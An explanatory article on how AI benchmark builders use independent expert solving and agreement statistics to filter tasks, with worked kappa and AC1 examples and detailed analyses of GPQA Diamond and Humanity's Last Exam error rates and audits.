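# Expert agreement as a test of whether a benchmark task has a stable solution procedure

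## The check and the agreement statistics behind it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with an answer or an automatic test, that researchers use to measure what a model can do. A score means little if the tasks are faulty, so many builders have several experts work on the same task separately and drop the task if their results do not match. This rule is an *agreement filter*, and the experts are annotators, the usual word for anyone who answers, labels or judges items for a dataset. Builders reason that if competent people get different results on a task, there is no settled way to solve it, and a model's failure on it is weak evidence about the model.

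Suppose a city publishes a table of building permits, with one row per permit, and the task is to find how many permits the city issued in 2023. The table has one column for the calendar year and another for the fiscal year, which begins in July. One analyst filters on the calendar year and counts 1,204 permits. A second analyst, who usually works on city budgets, filters on the fiscal year and counts 1,167. Both counted correctly. If the benchmark lists 1,204 as the right answer, a model that answers 1,167 fails, but this failure doesn't show whether the model can analyse a table.

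A task's *solution procedure* is the steps a competent person takes to get from its materials to a gradable result. In the permit task, the steps are to open the table, pick a year column, filter, and count. A solution procedure is *stable* when competent people working separately reach the same gradable result by the same or equivalent routes. The permit task has no stable procedure because it is *underspecified*, meaning that its wording and materials leave open a choice that changes the graded result. Writing "calendar year 2023" would fix this. The task also leaves open whether to count in a spreadsheet or in Python, but that choice doesn't make it underspecified because it doesn't affect the result.

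Real cases are harder to spot. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), a paper by employees of Bio.xyz about their own research agent, examines two tasks from BixBench, a benchmark of data analysis in biology. One task uses measurements of microRNAs (small RNA molecules) in the blood of patients with a muscle disease. One of its questions asks what percentage of the microRNAs differ significantly between patients and controls, before correcting for the number of tests run. It does not specify how to handle missing values, which microRNAs to include in the denominator, or which of two common versions of the t-test to use. Two other questions on the same data specify the correction methods and the significance threshold. The agent consistently answered those two correctly but got the first question wrong in the large majority of runs.

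The Bio.xyz employees take this as a sign that the expected answer depends on conventions the question leaves out. That is plausible, but they have an interest in that reading, and an error in the expected answer would produce the same pattern. To help settle the matter, they suggest having people redo some of the tasks independently.

Underspecified questions seem to be common. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier based on a language model over several widely used question-answering benchmarks, and it flagged between 16% and more than 50% of the questions as underspecified. They also rewrote flagged questions to remove the ambiguity, and models scored higher. This result is better evidence than the percentages, which depend on the classifier's accuracy, because the rewriting changed the questions but not the expected answers.

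### How the check runs

Someone writes the task and supplies a *reference answer*, the answer, query, patch or value that the benchmark treats as correct. The builder gives only the task to one or more other experts, who work separately. The builder then compares their results with each other and with the reference answer, and keeps the task, repairs it and tries again, or drops it.

*VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting images from the life sciences, follows this outline closely. One expert writes the question and its reference answer. A second expert, and often a third, answers the question without seeing the reference answer. Another reviewer checks that the images are understandable and the question is well specified. The task is kept only if the experts' answers agree with the reference answer or the experts reach a consensus in later review.

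Builders differ most in how they handle disagreements. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning step by step, three annotators mark the errors in each worked solution. When their marks conflict, each annotator sees the others' marks and reasons, and either accepts them or argues back. If all three still differ, the builders discard the solution. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice and respond to risk, three annotators labelled each sample and reviewers then settled the unresolved cases. The builders dropped eight samples, four because the scenario was ambiguous and contained no clear request, and four because more than one label was defensible. The ambiguous scenarios also led them to remove others with the same flaw, so a count of dropped tasks can understate the benefit of the check.

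*Adjudication* means settling a disagreement through discussion or a further expert's decision. It often keeps good tasks from being discarded. But once an annotator has read a colleague's reasons, their two results are no longer independent evidence, so the share of tasks on which annotators agreed at the first attempt is more informative than the share kept after adjudication.

### Solving a task and reviewing one

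In *independent solving*, an expert does the task from the materials alone, without seeing the reference answer or anyone else's work. In *task review*, an expert reads the task, usually with its reference answer, and judges whether it is sound, without solving it. Benchmark papers often call either one "expert validation", but the two catch different faults. A reviewer who reads the permit question next to "1,204, by calendar year" will probably find it reasonable and may not think of the fiscal year, whereas an expert solving the task has to choose a column to get the number.

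Task review can be thorough without requiring a person to solve any question with the answer hidden. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review for DataGovBench, a benchmark of questions about government data. Language models wrote the questions and the code to answer them. Human annotators, who could see the models' answers and code, then revised the questions, debugged the code and removed questions "too ambiguous to permit a definitive answer". A second group of experienced annotators marked each finished pair as good, ambiguous or wrong. Of 1,840 candidate questions, 211 remained.

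Hasegawa and colleagues also used agreement to reject questions. They had four language models answer each candidate question and removed the roughly 6% on which all four gave the same answer, because they considered those questions too easy. Agreement can therefore count for or against a task, depending on who agrees and what the builder wants to know.

*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, provides some evidence of what task review misses. It classed 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified, even though the benchmark's developers had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. The audit called a requirement ambiguous when the prompt did not state it and most models that had passed the official tests skipped it. This rule relies on what models do, and a human engineer might have filled some of those gaps correctly. But it shows what happens when a solver has only the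 prompt, which a reviewer who has the solution does not see.

Two experts can also reach the same answer by different steps. Most filters miss this because they compare answers, which are easy to compare. Suppose two analysts use different versions of the t-test on the microRNA data and each finds 14 significant molecules. The task passes the filter, although the question doesn't specify which test to use and a slightly different dataset would have given the analysts different answers. Conversely, two people can follow identical steps and get different answers because one of them mistypes a number. Comparing steps would catch both problems, but the builder would need a record of each person's work and would have to judge which differences matter.

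### Why two experts differ

An unclear task is the fault that an agreement filter is supposed to find, but it is one of several reasons for a mismatch.

Careful wording can fix some unclear tasks, like the permit count. On others, experts disagree about method even when they read the question the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), researchers had 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code test the same six hypotheses on one dataset of stock-market trades. The agents disagreed much as human research teams do, which the paper attributes to the lack of a uniquely best choice of measure and statistical model for many empirical questions. A builder can specify those choices in the prompt to give the task a stable procedure, but the task then no longer tests whether the solver can choose well.

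An expert may also make a mistake, and if the builder drops a sound task because of it, that is a *false rejection*. Too little effort has a similar effect, and working conditions influence how much effort experts make. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, collects evidence that flat pay per item rewards speed and that tight deadlines lead to superficial judgements. Haste can raise agreement as well as lower it, since two people in a hurry may both settle for the most obvious reading.

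When two solvers give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer, that suggests the reference answer is wrong. With only one solver, the builder can't tell whether the reference answer or the solver is wrong, which is a good reason to pay for a second solver.

The grader can also be too strict. It may reject "12.3%" when the reference answer is "12.34%", so two experts who agree in substance appear to disagree. In coding tasks, this fault tends to occur alongside an unclear task description. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a system that builds coding benchmarks automatically, three engineers from the builders' own organisation reviewed 30 tasks and 58 verdicts from the automatic grader. They rated 40 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails on tasks whose descriptions omitted details of the code change the project had accepted, such as the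 permitted values of a setting. The grader penalised the model for not guessing these details. Either a fuller description or a more lenient grader would have prevented the errors. Only one engineer rated each task, so it is unknown whether a second would have rated the verdicts the same way.

The mismatch alone is not enough to tell which of these reasons explains it. Someone has to read how the experts reached their answers, so some benchmark builders ask them for written justifications as well.

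### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

When annotators choose from a short list of labels, as reviewers do when they mark each task "sound" or "unsound", benchmark papers usually report how well they agreed across the whole set. The simplest measure is *raw agreement* (po), the share of items on which the labels match. Because people who label at random also match some of the time, *chance-corrected agreement* measures agreement beyond what annotators would reach if they guessed, using each label as often as they usually do.

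The best-known measure of it is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here pe is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the rates at which the two annotators use each label, then adding up the products, gives its value. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

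Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that 3 against 4 on a rating scale counts less than 1 against 5. When two annotators have labelled everything, alpha pools their labels to calculate the chance term. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, does the same, and alpha approaches it on large sets. James's claim that alpha equals Cohen's kappa in this case is not quite right.

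Two invented examples show what the correction for chance does. In each, annotators A and B judge the same 100 tasks.

| Mostly sound tasks | B: sound | B: unsound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sound | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| A: unsound | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 90%. Each annotator says "sound" 95% of the time, so pe = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

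| Evenly mixed tasks | B: sound | B: unsound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sound | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: unsound | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is again 90%, but pe is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Alpha is almost the same as kappa in both examples, at −0.05 and 0.80.

Many people find the result for the mostly sound tasks absurd. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a similar case, with 125 items, 94% raw agreement and a Scott's pi of −0.03. Gwet argues that the usual chance term goes wrong when one label dominates, and proposes a coefficient, AC1, that uses a different chance term. Gwet assumes that chance agreement arises only on items where at least one annotator is guessing, and that with two labels a guess matches half the time.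 Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of one label. The chance agreement, pe, is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). For the mostly sound tasks, pe is 0.095, compared with 0.905 for kappa, and AC1 is about 0.89. For the evenly mixed tasks, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

Whether AC1 is an improvement depends on what one wants to know. The table of mostly sound tasks is almost what two people would produce if they never read the tasks and ticked "sound" at random 95% of the time. On average they would agree on "sound" for about 90 tasks and on "unsound" for fewer than one. AC1 is still 0.89 because its formula is based on the assumption that lopsided labels mean little guessing. That may be true of careful annotators with a good set of tasks, but it cannot be checked from the table. A benchmark builder mostly wants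 to know whether a warning about a task deserves attention. Here ten tasks received a warning from one annotator, and none received a warning from both. Kappa is the better guide for that purpose, though ten warnings are too few to conclude much from.

The same effect appears in published figures. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models steer a simulated robot. Three annotators judged recordings of the models' attempts on nine criteria, including whether the model had located the right object. The majority said it had in about 97% of the 3,360 attempts.

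| Criterion | Majority said yes | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Located the right object | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.723 | 0.982 |
| Noticed its own error | 44.7% | 96.4% | 0.951 | 0.953 |

Fleiss' kappa, a version of the coefficient for more than two annotators, is much lower for locating the object than for noticing an error, even though the annotators were unanimous slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a skewed rate of positive labels, which inflates the agreement expected by chance. Working backwards from their figures, chance agreement is roughly 94% for locating the object and 51% for noticing an error. Agreement on the object criterion can therefore exceed chance by only about 6 percentage points, and a few split votes remove much of that margin. These labels judge robot runs, but the same arithmetic applies to screening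 tasks, so a kappa or an AC1 reported without the label rates is hard to interpret.

### From the whole set to the single task

All these coefficients describe a set of annotations, whereas a builder applying an agreement filter decides on each task separately, without using the coefficient. A builder who keeps every task that both annotators call sound would keep 90 of the mostly sound tasks, where kappa is −0.05, and 45 of the evenly mixed ones, where kappa is 0.80.

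Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, calculated how many hard items a dataset with high agreement can contain. Computational linguists customarily accepted a whole dataset if kappa reached about 0.67 and discarded it otherwise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman instead assumed that items are either easy, in which case annotators always agree, or hard, in which case each annotator flips a coin. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and match on 900, with both labels equally common. Kappa is 0.80, as for the evenly mixed tasks above. The 100 mismatches must all be hard items. Since two annotators flipping coins agree half the time, there should be about 100 more hard items among the 900 matches, or 11% of the matches. At 95% confidence, that share could be as high as 13.8%.

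Now suppose five annotators all agree on 660 of the 1,000 items. Kappa is then probably about 0.64, below the customary threshold. But if annotators flip coins on hard items, as the model assumes, all five agree on such an item only one time in 16, so at most 5% of the 660 are hard, at the same confidence. This set therefore yields a cleaner selection than the earlier one despite its lower kappa. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman admit that the model is crude, since difficulty comes in degrees and annotators also make mistakes on easy items.

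Chance agreement is mostly a problem when experts choose from a short list of labels, as they do when reviewing tasks. Experts who solve a task usually produce a number, a name or a piece of code, and there are so many possible wrong answers that they are unlikely to match by chance. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* used a labelling scheme with so many categories that chance agreement was close to zero, so it reported raw agreement as its kappa. If the two analysts in the permit example had each picked a number between 1 and 2,000 at random, they would have matched one time in 2,000. Twelve annotators flipping coins to choose between "sound" and "unsound" would be unanimous about as often.

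However, people who get a task wrong rarely pick numbers at random. If a footnote warns that the permit table lists renewals twice, and both analysts overlook it, they will get the same wrong count. This is a *shared error*, and correcting for chance does not remove it.

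## GPQA: experts answering each other's science questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues at New York University released it in 2023. It has 448 questions with four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). "Google-proof" means a skilled person from another field should struggle with the questions even with a search engine.

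Five people besides the writer tried each question, which contributed to the benchmark's cost of about $120,000. Two were expert validators from the writer's own field. They had to pick an option, so they solved the question independently. The writer could revise the question once, after the first expert's attempt, and the second expert then answered the revised version. The other three were experts in different fields, whom the builders called non-experts. They could use the web and spent more than 35 minutes on a question on average, but they chose the writer's option only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

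### From 65% to 74%

On the full, unfiltered set of questions, the expert validators chose the same answer as the question's writer 65% of the time. At face value, up to 35% of the questions could contain a mistake, be ambiguous or have no correct option.

Rein considered this too pessimistic. The questions are very hard, and two experts in the same subfield may know different things, so some mismatches must be validators' errors on good questions. The builders read all the validators' responses and found that in 25% of the mismatches, the validator admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreements raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74% and lowers the share of possibly faulty questions from 35% to about 26%.

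That 26% could overstate or understate the share of faulty questions. It includes sound questions on which a validator made an unnoticed mistake, and it leaves out faulty questions on which the validator gave the same answer as the writer anyway. The correction also rests on weaker evidence than the original 65%, because validators can recognise their mistakes only after learning the writer's answer. The extra 9 points therefore come from something close to adjudication.

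The percentages are also shares of validators' answers, not of questions. With two validators per question, a 35% mismatch rate means that the share of questions with at least one mismatch could be anywhere from 35%, if both validators always missed the same questions, to 70%, if they never did.

### The Diamond subset

Most published GPQA scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For a question to be included, both expert validators must have chosen the writer's option, or one must have chosen it and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. In addition, at most one of the three non-experts can have answered correctly, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models.

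Later descriptions often leave out the second way a question can qualify for Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* and Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, both describe Diamond as the questions that both experts answered correctly. The actual rule is looser and keeps some good questions that would otherwise be rejected because one expert made a mistake, but only one expert reached the answer to those questions unaided.

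The difficulty rule works partly against the agreement filter. If the writer's answer is wrong, a non-expert who reasons correctly will be marked wrong, and the question will look hard. A question is also likely to pass the difficulty rule if the non-experts guess at random, because the chance that at most one of three guessers picks the writer's option is about 84%. The subset therefore relies on the two experts to keep faulty questions out.

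### The right option for the wrong reason

Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of the 198 Diamond questions are sound, even though each has either two matching experts or one match and an explained miss. The lower figure is the agreement rate for the unfiltered set, which filtering should improve on. The upper figure would hold if no validator ever matched the writer by luck or through a shared error. When such a match occurs on an unsound question, the filter makes a *false acceptance*. Rein guessed that false acceptances were rare but had not measured them. The only way Rein could see to do so was to have writers and validators meet and compare how each had understood the question.

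A question that Vals AI prints in its prompt shows how easily different reasoning can lead to the same option. It gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would make it possible to tell the states apart. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly ħ (the reduced Planck constant) divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger. But a solver who wrongly uses only the longer lifetime gets 7 × 10⁻⁸ and picks the same option. So does someone who forgets to divide Planck's constant by 2π, or who just picks the biggest number. These errors do no harm here because the question is sound, but on an unsound question, an equally coarse list of options could hide the fact that two experts had understood it differently.

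Rein discusses a physics question that critics on social media had pointed out as faulty. It concerns a quantum channel, a rule for how the state of a quantum system, ρ, changes under noise or some other process. The rule can take the form

E(ρ) = Σ Aᵢ ρ Aᵢ†

where the matrices Aᵢ are called Kraus operators. They must satisfy a completeness condition, Σ Aᵢ†Aᵢ = I, which keeps the total probability at 1. The question listed some Kraus operators and asked for the correct representation of E(ρ). However, it called them the operators of a *state*, and states do not have Kraus operators. The second validator pointed this out and suggested better wording, but the single round of revision was already over, so the flaw stayed in.

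Rein argues that experts could still answer the question consistently. A physicist who got in touch after the release could tell that the writer's option was right because it was linear in ρ and met the completeness condition. The wording was wrong, but it left open no choice that would change the answer, so the question was not underspecified.

The first validator is weaker evidence for this. Rein counts this person as agreeing with the writer, but the validator's comment begins "I made a careless mistake, indeed" and then explains how a solver could have found the answer by elimination. The validator had apparently chosen another option and agreed with the writer only later.

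Rein also says that the first operator's coefficient in the question, √(1 − 3p/4), should have been √(3/4 − 3p/4), where p is the strength of the noise, but this correction is doubtful. In the usual textbook version of this channel, the first coefficient is √(1 − 3p/4) and the other three are √(p/4), so their squares add up to 1, as completeness requires. With Rein's value, the squares would add up to 3/4. The coefficient in the question was therefore correct, unless the other operators had unusual coefficients.

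### Agreement as a ceiling on scores

Rein argues that a benchmark with mistakes in it is still useful, except at the top of its score range. Suppose 74% of the questions are sound, and models learn to answer those before they start matching the writers on the faulty ones. Up to 74%, a higher score then means more knowledge of science or better reasoning. Above 74%, a model can only improve by choosing the options that writers wrongly believed to be correct. Models can predict some of these mistakes, because writers share common misconceptions and many typing errors are obvious. Predicting them may even be a useful skill, but it isn't the one the benchmark is supposed to measure. Differences between models' scores above the agreement rate therefore don't clearly show which model knows more science or reasons better.

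Rein applied the 74% ceiling to the unfiltered set and thought scores above that on Diamond would still reflect real ability, because Diamond should contain fewer mistakes.

The ceiling needs a small adjustment for guessing. If a share *s* of the questions is sound, a model that answers all of those correctly and guesses among four options on the rest will score

s + (1 − s) / 4

on average. With *s* at 74%, that is 80.5%. Where a question has two defensible options, a good model will narrow the choice to those two and match the writer half the time, which raises the ceiling further.

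### What scores of 95% imply

Models now score far above either figure. On 1 September 2026, the highest score Vals AI listed was 95.45%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The order at the top means little, since the standard error of a 95% score on 198 questions is about 1.5 points. Even at lower scores, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's averages ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and settings, and that these differences were not statistically significant.

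A score of 95.45% means missing nine questions. If only 74% of Diamond were sound, about 51 questions would be faulty, and the model would have to match the writer's answer on at least 42 of them, which it couldn't do by guessing. If the model guessed among four options on every faulty question, nine misses would suggest at most about 12 faulty questions, or 6% of the subset. If it could always narrow the choice to two, nine misses would suggest at most about 18, or 9%. So either more than 90% of Diamond is sound, or the models have some way other than guessing to match the writers' answers.

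Land and Bikel offer some evidence that most of the questions are sound. They collected 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks and tested whether more capable models were more or less likely to choose each question's reference answer. If more capable models are less likely to choose it, the reference answer may be wrong. The method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis, or 3.6%, compared with 4.6% of questions across all the benchmarks.

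Land and Bikel had no experts to check GPQA's reference answers, so they treated them all as correct and counted the six as false alarms. Some of the six look doubtful, however. One asks which of several problems in handling genetic data are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. The reference answer names two problems and the leading alternative adds a third, and an expert's choice between them could well depend on which errors that expert has run into. The method also misses a wrong reference answer when the writer's mistake is predictable and more capable models predict it, because those models then move towards the reference answer and the question looks sound.

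One audit gives a much higher estimate. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher who relied heavily on language models for the checking, puts the defective share of Diamond at 26% or more. Its summary gives two different error rates for another benchmark, 47% and 58%, which makes its figures harder to trust. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, because it would require today's best models to match the writers on more than 80% of the defective questions.

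Leaked answers could make that possible. GPQA is public, and a model that had seen the questions and answers during training could reproduce even the wrong answers. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which compares a new test with GPQA, acknowledges that its audit cannot rule this out. The most relevant experiment is in *VeRA* (2026), which turned the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants, and no model dropped by more than 2.3 points. Models that had only memorised the original wording should have done worse on the variants.

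This comparison is not conclusive. Language models, not experts, validated the answers to the variants, and a model that had learned the reasoning behind a leaked answer might apply it to a similar question. The researchers do not use the comparison as a test of familiarity. The best model in it scored under 87% on the originals, so the comparison is not direct evidence about the models now at 95%. Those models' scores support the same conclusion as the comparison, because a model that had memorised the whole answer key would score close to 100%, and none of those listed does.

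There is less evidence on whether models have learned to anticipate writers' mistakes. Rein's argument makes this plausible for typing errors and common misconceptions, and a handful of questions would be enough to add a few points to a score. Researchers could test this by correcting some faulty questions so that a different option becomes right, then checking whether the models switch to it.

The high scores are probably due mainly to sound questions. Models from several competing companies have reached the same narrow range, and the comparison of original and rewritten questions shows no sign that models memorised the wording. Leaks and predictable mistakes may still account for part of the last few points, where the best models now differ.

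### Experts as a yardstick

Builders also use the experts' results to show how well people do on a benchmark. For Diamond, the validators' accuracy is a poor guide, because the builders chose the questions partly by whether those validators had answered them correctly. The same experts would do worse on new questions of equal difficulty. At least one of the two validators answered each Diamond question correctly, so their accuracy cannot be below 50%, even if they guessed every answer. If both were right on two-thirds of the questions and only one was right on the rest, their accuracy would be 83%.

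The selection also lowers the non-experts' result. Diamond includes only questions that at most one in three non-experts answered correctly, so they can't score above 33%. Part of the gap between experts and non-experts on Diamond therefore comes from this rule.

The 65% from the unfiltered set avoids this bias, but it describes a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis nevertheless cites it when describing Diamond. A fairer baseline needs experts who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited such experts, who had PhDs, and compared them with its o1 model, which scored 77.3% on a single attempt (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report reprinted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

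That result also weakens the case for using raw agreement as a ceiling. OpenAI's experts chose a different answer from the writer's about 30% of the time, on questions that had already passed the filter. If no more than about 9% of Diamond is faulty, as the models' scores suggest assuming no leaks, then at least two-thirds of those misses were on sound questions. In that case, a 70% ceiling based on the experts' agreement with the writers would have been more than 20 points too low. Validators' errors probably also explain much of the original 35% mismatch, and more than the quarter of it that the validators acknowledged as their own mistakes.

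## Humanity's Last Exam and VIALS: hard questions with and without independent solving

GPQA had two experts answer every question. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was meant to be larger and harder, and relied on reviewers instead. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, released HLE in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees. The public set has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, 41% of them in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short, exact answer.

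### Models first, then reviewers

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before submitting it. An automatic judge compared the models' answers with the contributor's reference answer. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

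Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read these questions. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final questions from these, which the makers divided between the public set and a private one.

This was a light form of task review. Reviewers concentrated on whether a question met the guidelines. They did not have to solve it, or fully check the contributor's worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can notice a vague question in five minutes, but can rarely find an error in a page of graduate-level algebra in that time. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), keeps the exemption from full checking but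 omits the time limit.

HLE's makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of its questions in full, then removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the students had found, such as a reliance on rounded numbers. They followed this with a second sample, and from this work estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set, or about 385 questions.

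The 15.4% figure is imprecise. Phan and colleagues give the size of each sample as 300, and the *Nature* version gives it as 200. No whole number of questions out of either 200 or 300 comes to 15.4%, so the makers must have made a further adjustment. With 200 questions, the sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points in either direction. The students, the organisers and the question's author also discussed each reported error until they reached a consensus, so the rate reflects that consensus rather than the students' first answers. The two samples cover at most 600 questions, and the rest could enter the exam without anyone but the contributor having solved them.

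### How selecting for failure concentrates errors

The rule that models must fail makes this gap more serious. Like GPQA's difficulty rule, it favours questions with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer. Models are marked wrong on all 50 and on 95 (10%) of the 950 sound questions. The filter keeps these 145 questions, which raises the share with a wrong reference answer from 5% to 34%.

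In general, if *w* is the share of submissions with a wrong reference answer and *f* is the share of sound questions that models fail, the share of wrong answers in the kept set is

w / (w + (1 − w) f)

With *w* at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are.

| Sound questions that models fail | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share of kept questions with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
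| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 21% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 5% | about 98 | 51% |

Stronger models make the problem worse because they answer more of the sound questions correctly, so filtering removes those questions and leaves the faulty ones. If a builder uses the same writers to find questions that next year's models get wrong, a higher proportion of those questions will contain the writers' mistakes.

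About 19% of attempts in HLE passed the model check, which is enough for a rough version of this calculation. If every attempt had been a separate question, and models had failed every faulty one, a 5% error rate among submissions would have become 27% among the questions sent to reviewers. But some attempts were probably repeats, since a contributor could edit a question and try again. HLE's guidelines encouraged some edits, such as changing the number of options when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Repeated editing is another source of errors, because an edit that accidentally makes a question ambiguous also makes models more likely to fail it.

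Two things lower the share of faulty questions. Models sometimes make the same mistake as the writer, or pick the writer's wrong option by chance, so they don't fail every faulty question. Reviewers also remove some afterwards. To bring 34% down to HLE's estimated 15.4%, they would have to catch about two-thirds of the wrong answers without rejecting any sound questions. That would be hard for reviewers who may stop checking after five minutes. An expert who solves the question without seeing the reference answer is better placed to catch such errors, because a correct solution will conflict with a wrong reference answer.

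### The dispute over biology and chemistry

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which also released BixBench, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It used human review and AI analysis to compare HLE's answers with published research. About 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

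This method starts from the reference answer and looks for evidence against it. It can expose a wrong answer, but it doesn't show whether two experts working separately would have reached the same answer.

HLE's makers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* with their own peer review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The review used several reviewers and gave authors a chance to respond, and it found disagreement on about 18% of the questions. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, which they consider close to FutureHouse's result. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

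More than half of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule. The 18% figure is probably the better estimate of how many answers are wrong, provided reviewers didn't simply give way to the question contributors. Contributors had a stake in the outcome, because an accepted question earned them co-authorship of the paper and possibly a prize of $500 or $5,000. The 25% figure is closer to what an agreement filter would measure, because it includes objections that disappeared only after someone supplied missing information.

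Second, the makers argue that HLE deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often cannot verify from the literature. This is a fair reply to an audit that relied on the literature, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that each question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor has seen the experiment, other experts can predict its result but cannot confirm it, so the question may lack a stable solution procedure even if its answer is true.

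They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, whereas some outside reviewers looked for support for an open-ended answer. This is a good objection to those reviews, but independent solving would have avoided the problem, because a solver has to choose among the same options as the model.

After the release, the makers paid people to report errors, and they later announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would update regularly.

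### Repairing the exam

The largest audit came in February 2026 from Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops language models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted all 2,500 public questions into three groups.

| Group | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also attempted the question eight times, and the auditors compared the results with the reference answer. Internal experts then decided whether the question could stay as it was. If a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose one or combined them. Questions went into the uncertain group when they needed a specialist the auditors didn't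 have or when experts could not settle a disagreement.

The revised and uncertain groups make up 73% of HLE, but not every question in them is wrong. The revised group includes questions whose only fault was in the worked solution, which isn't used in grading. The uncertain group is partly a result of the auditors' limits, since they attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

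The score changes give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues compared scores on text-only questions and counted a question as revised only if its wording or reference answer had changed. The last column below is an estimate from their figures.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
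| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

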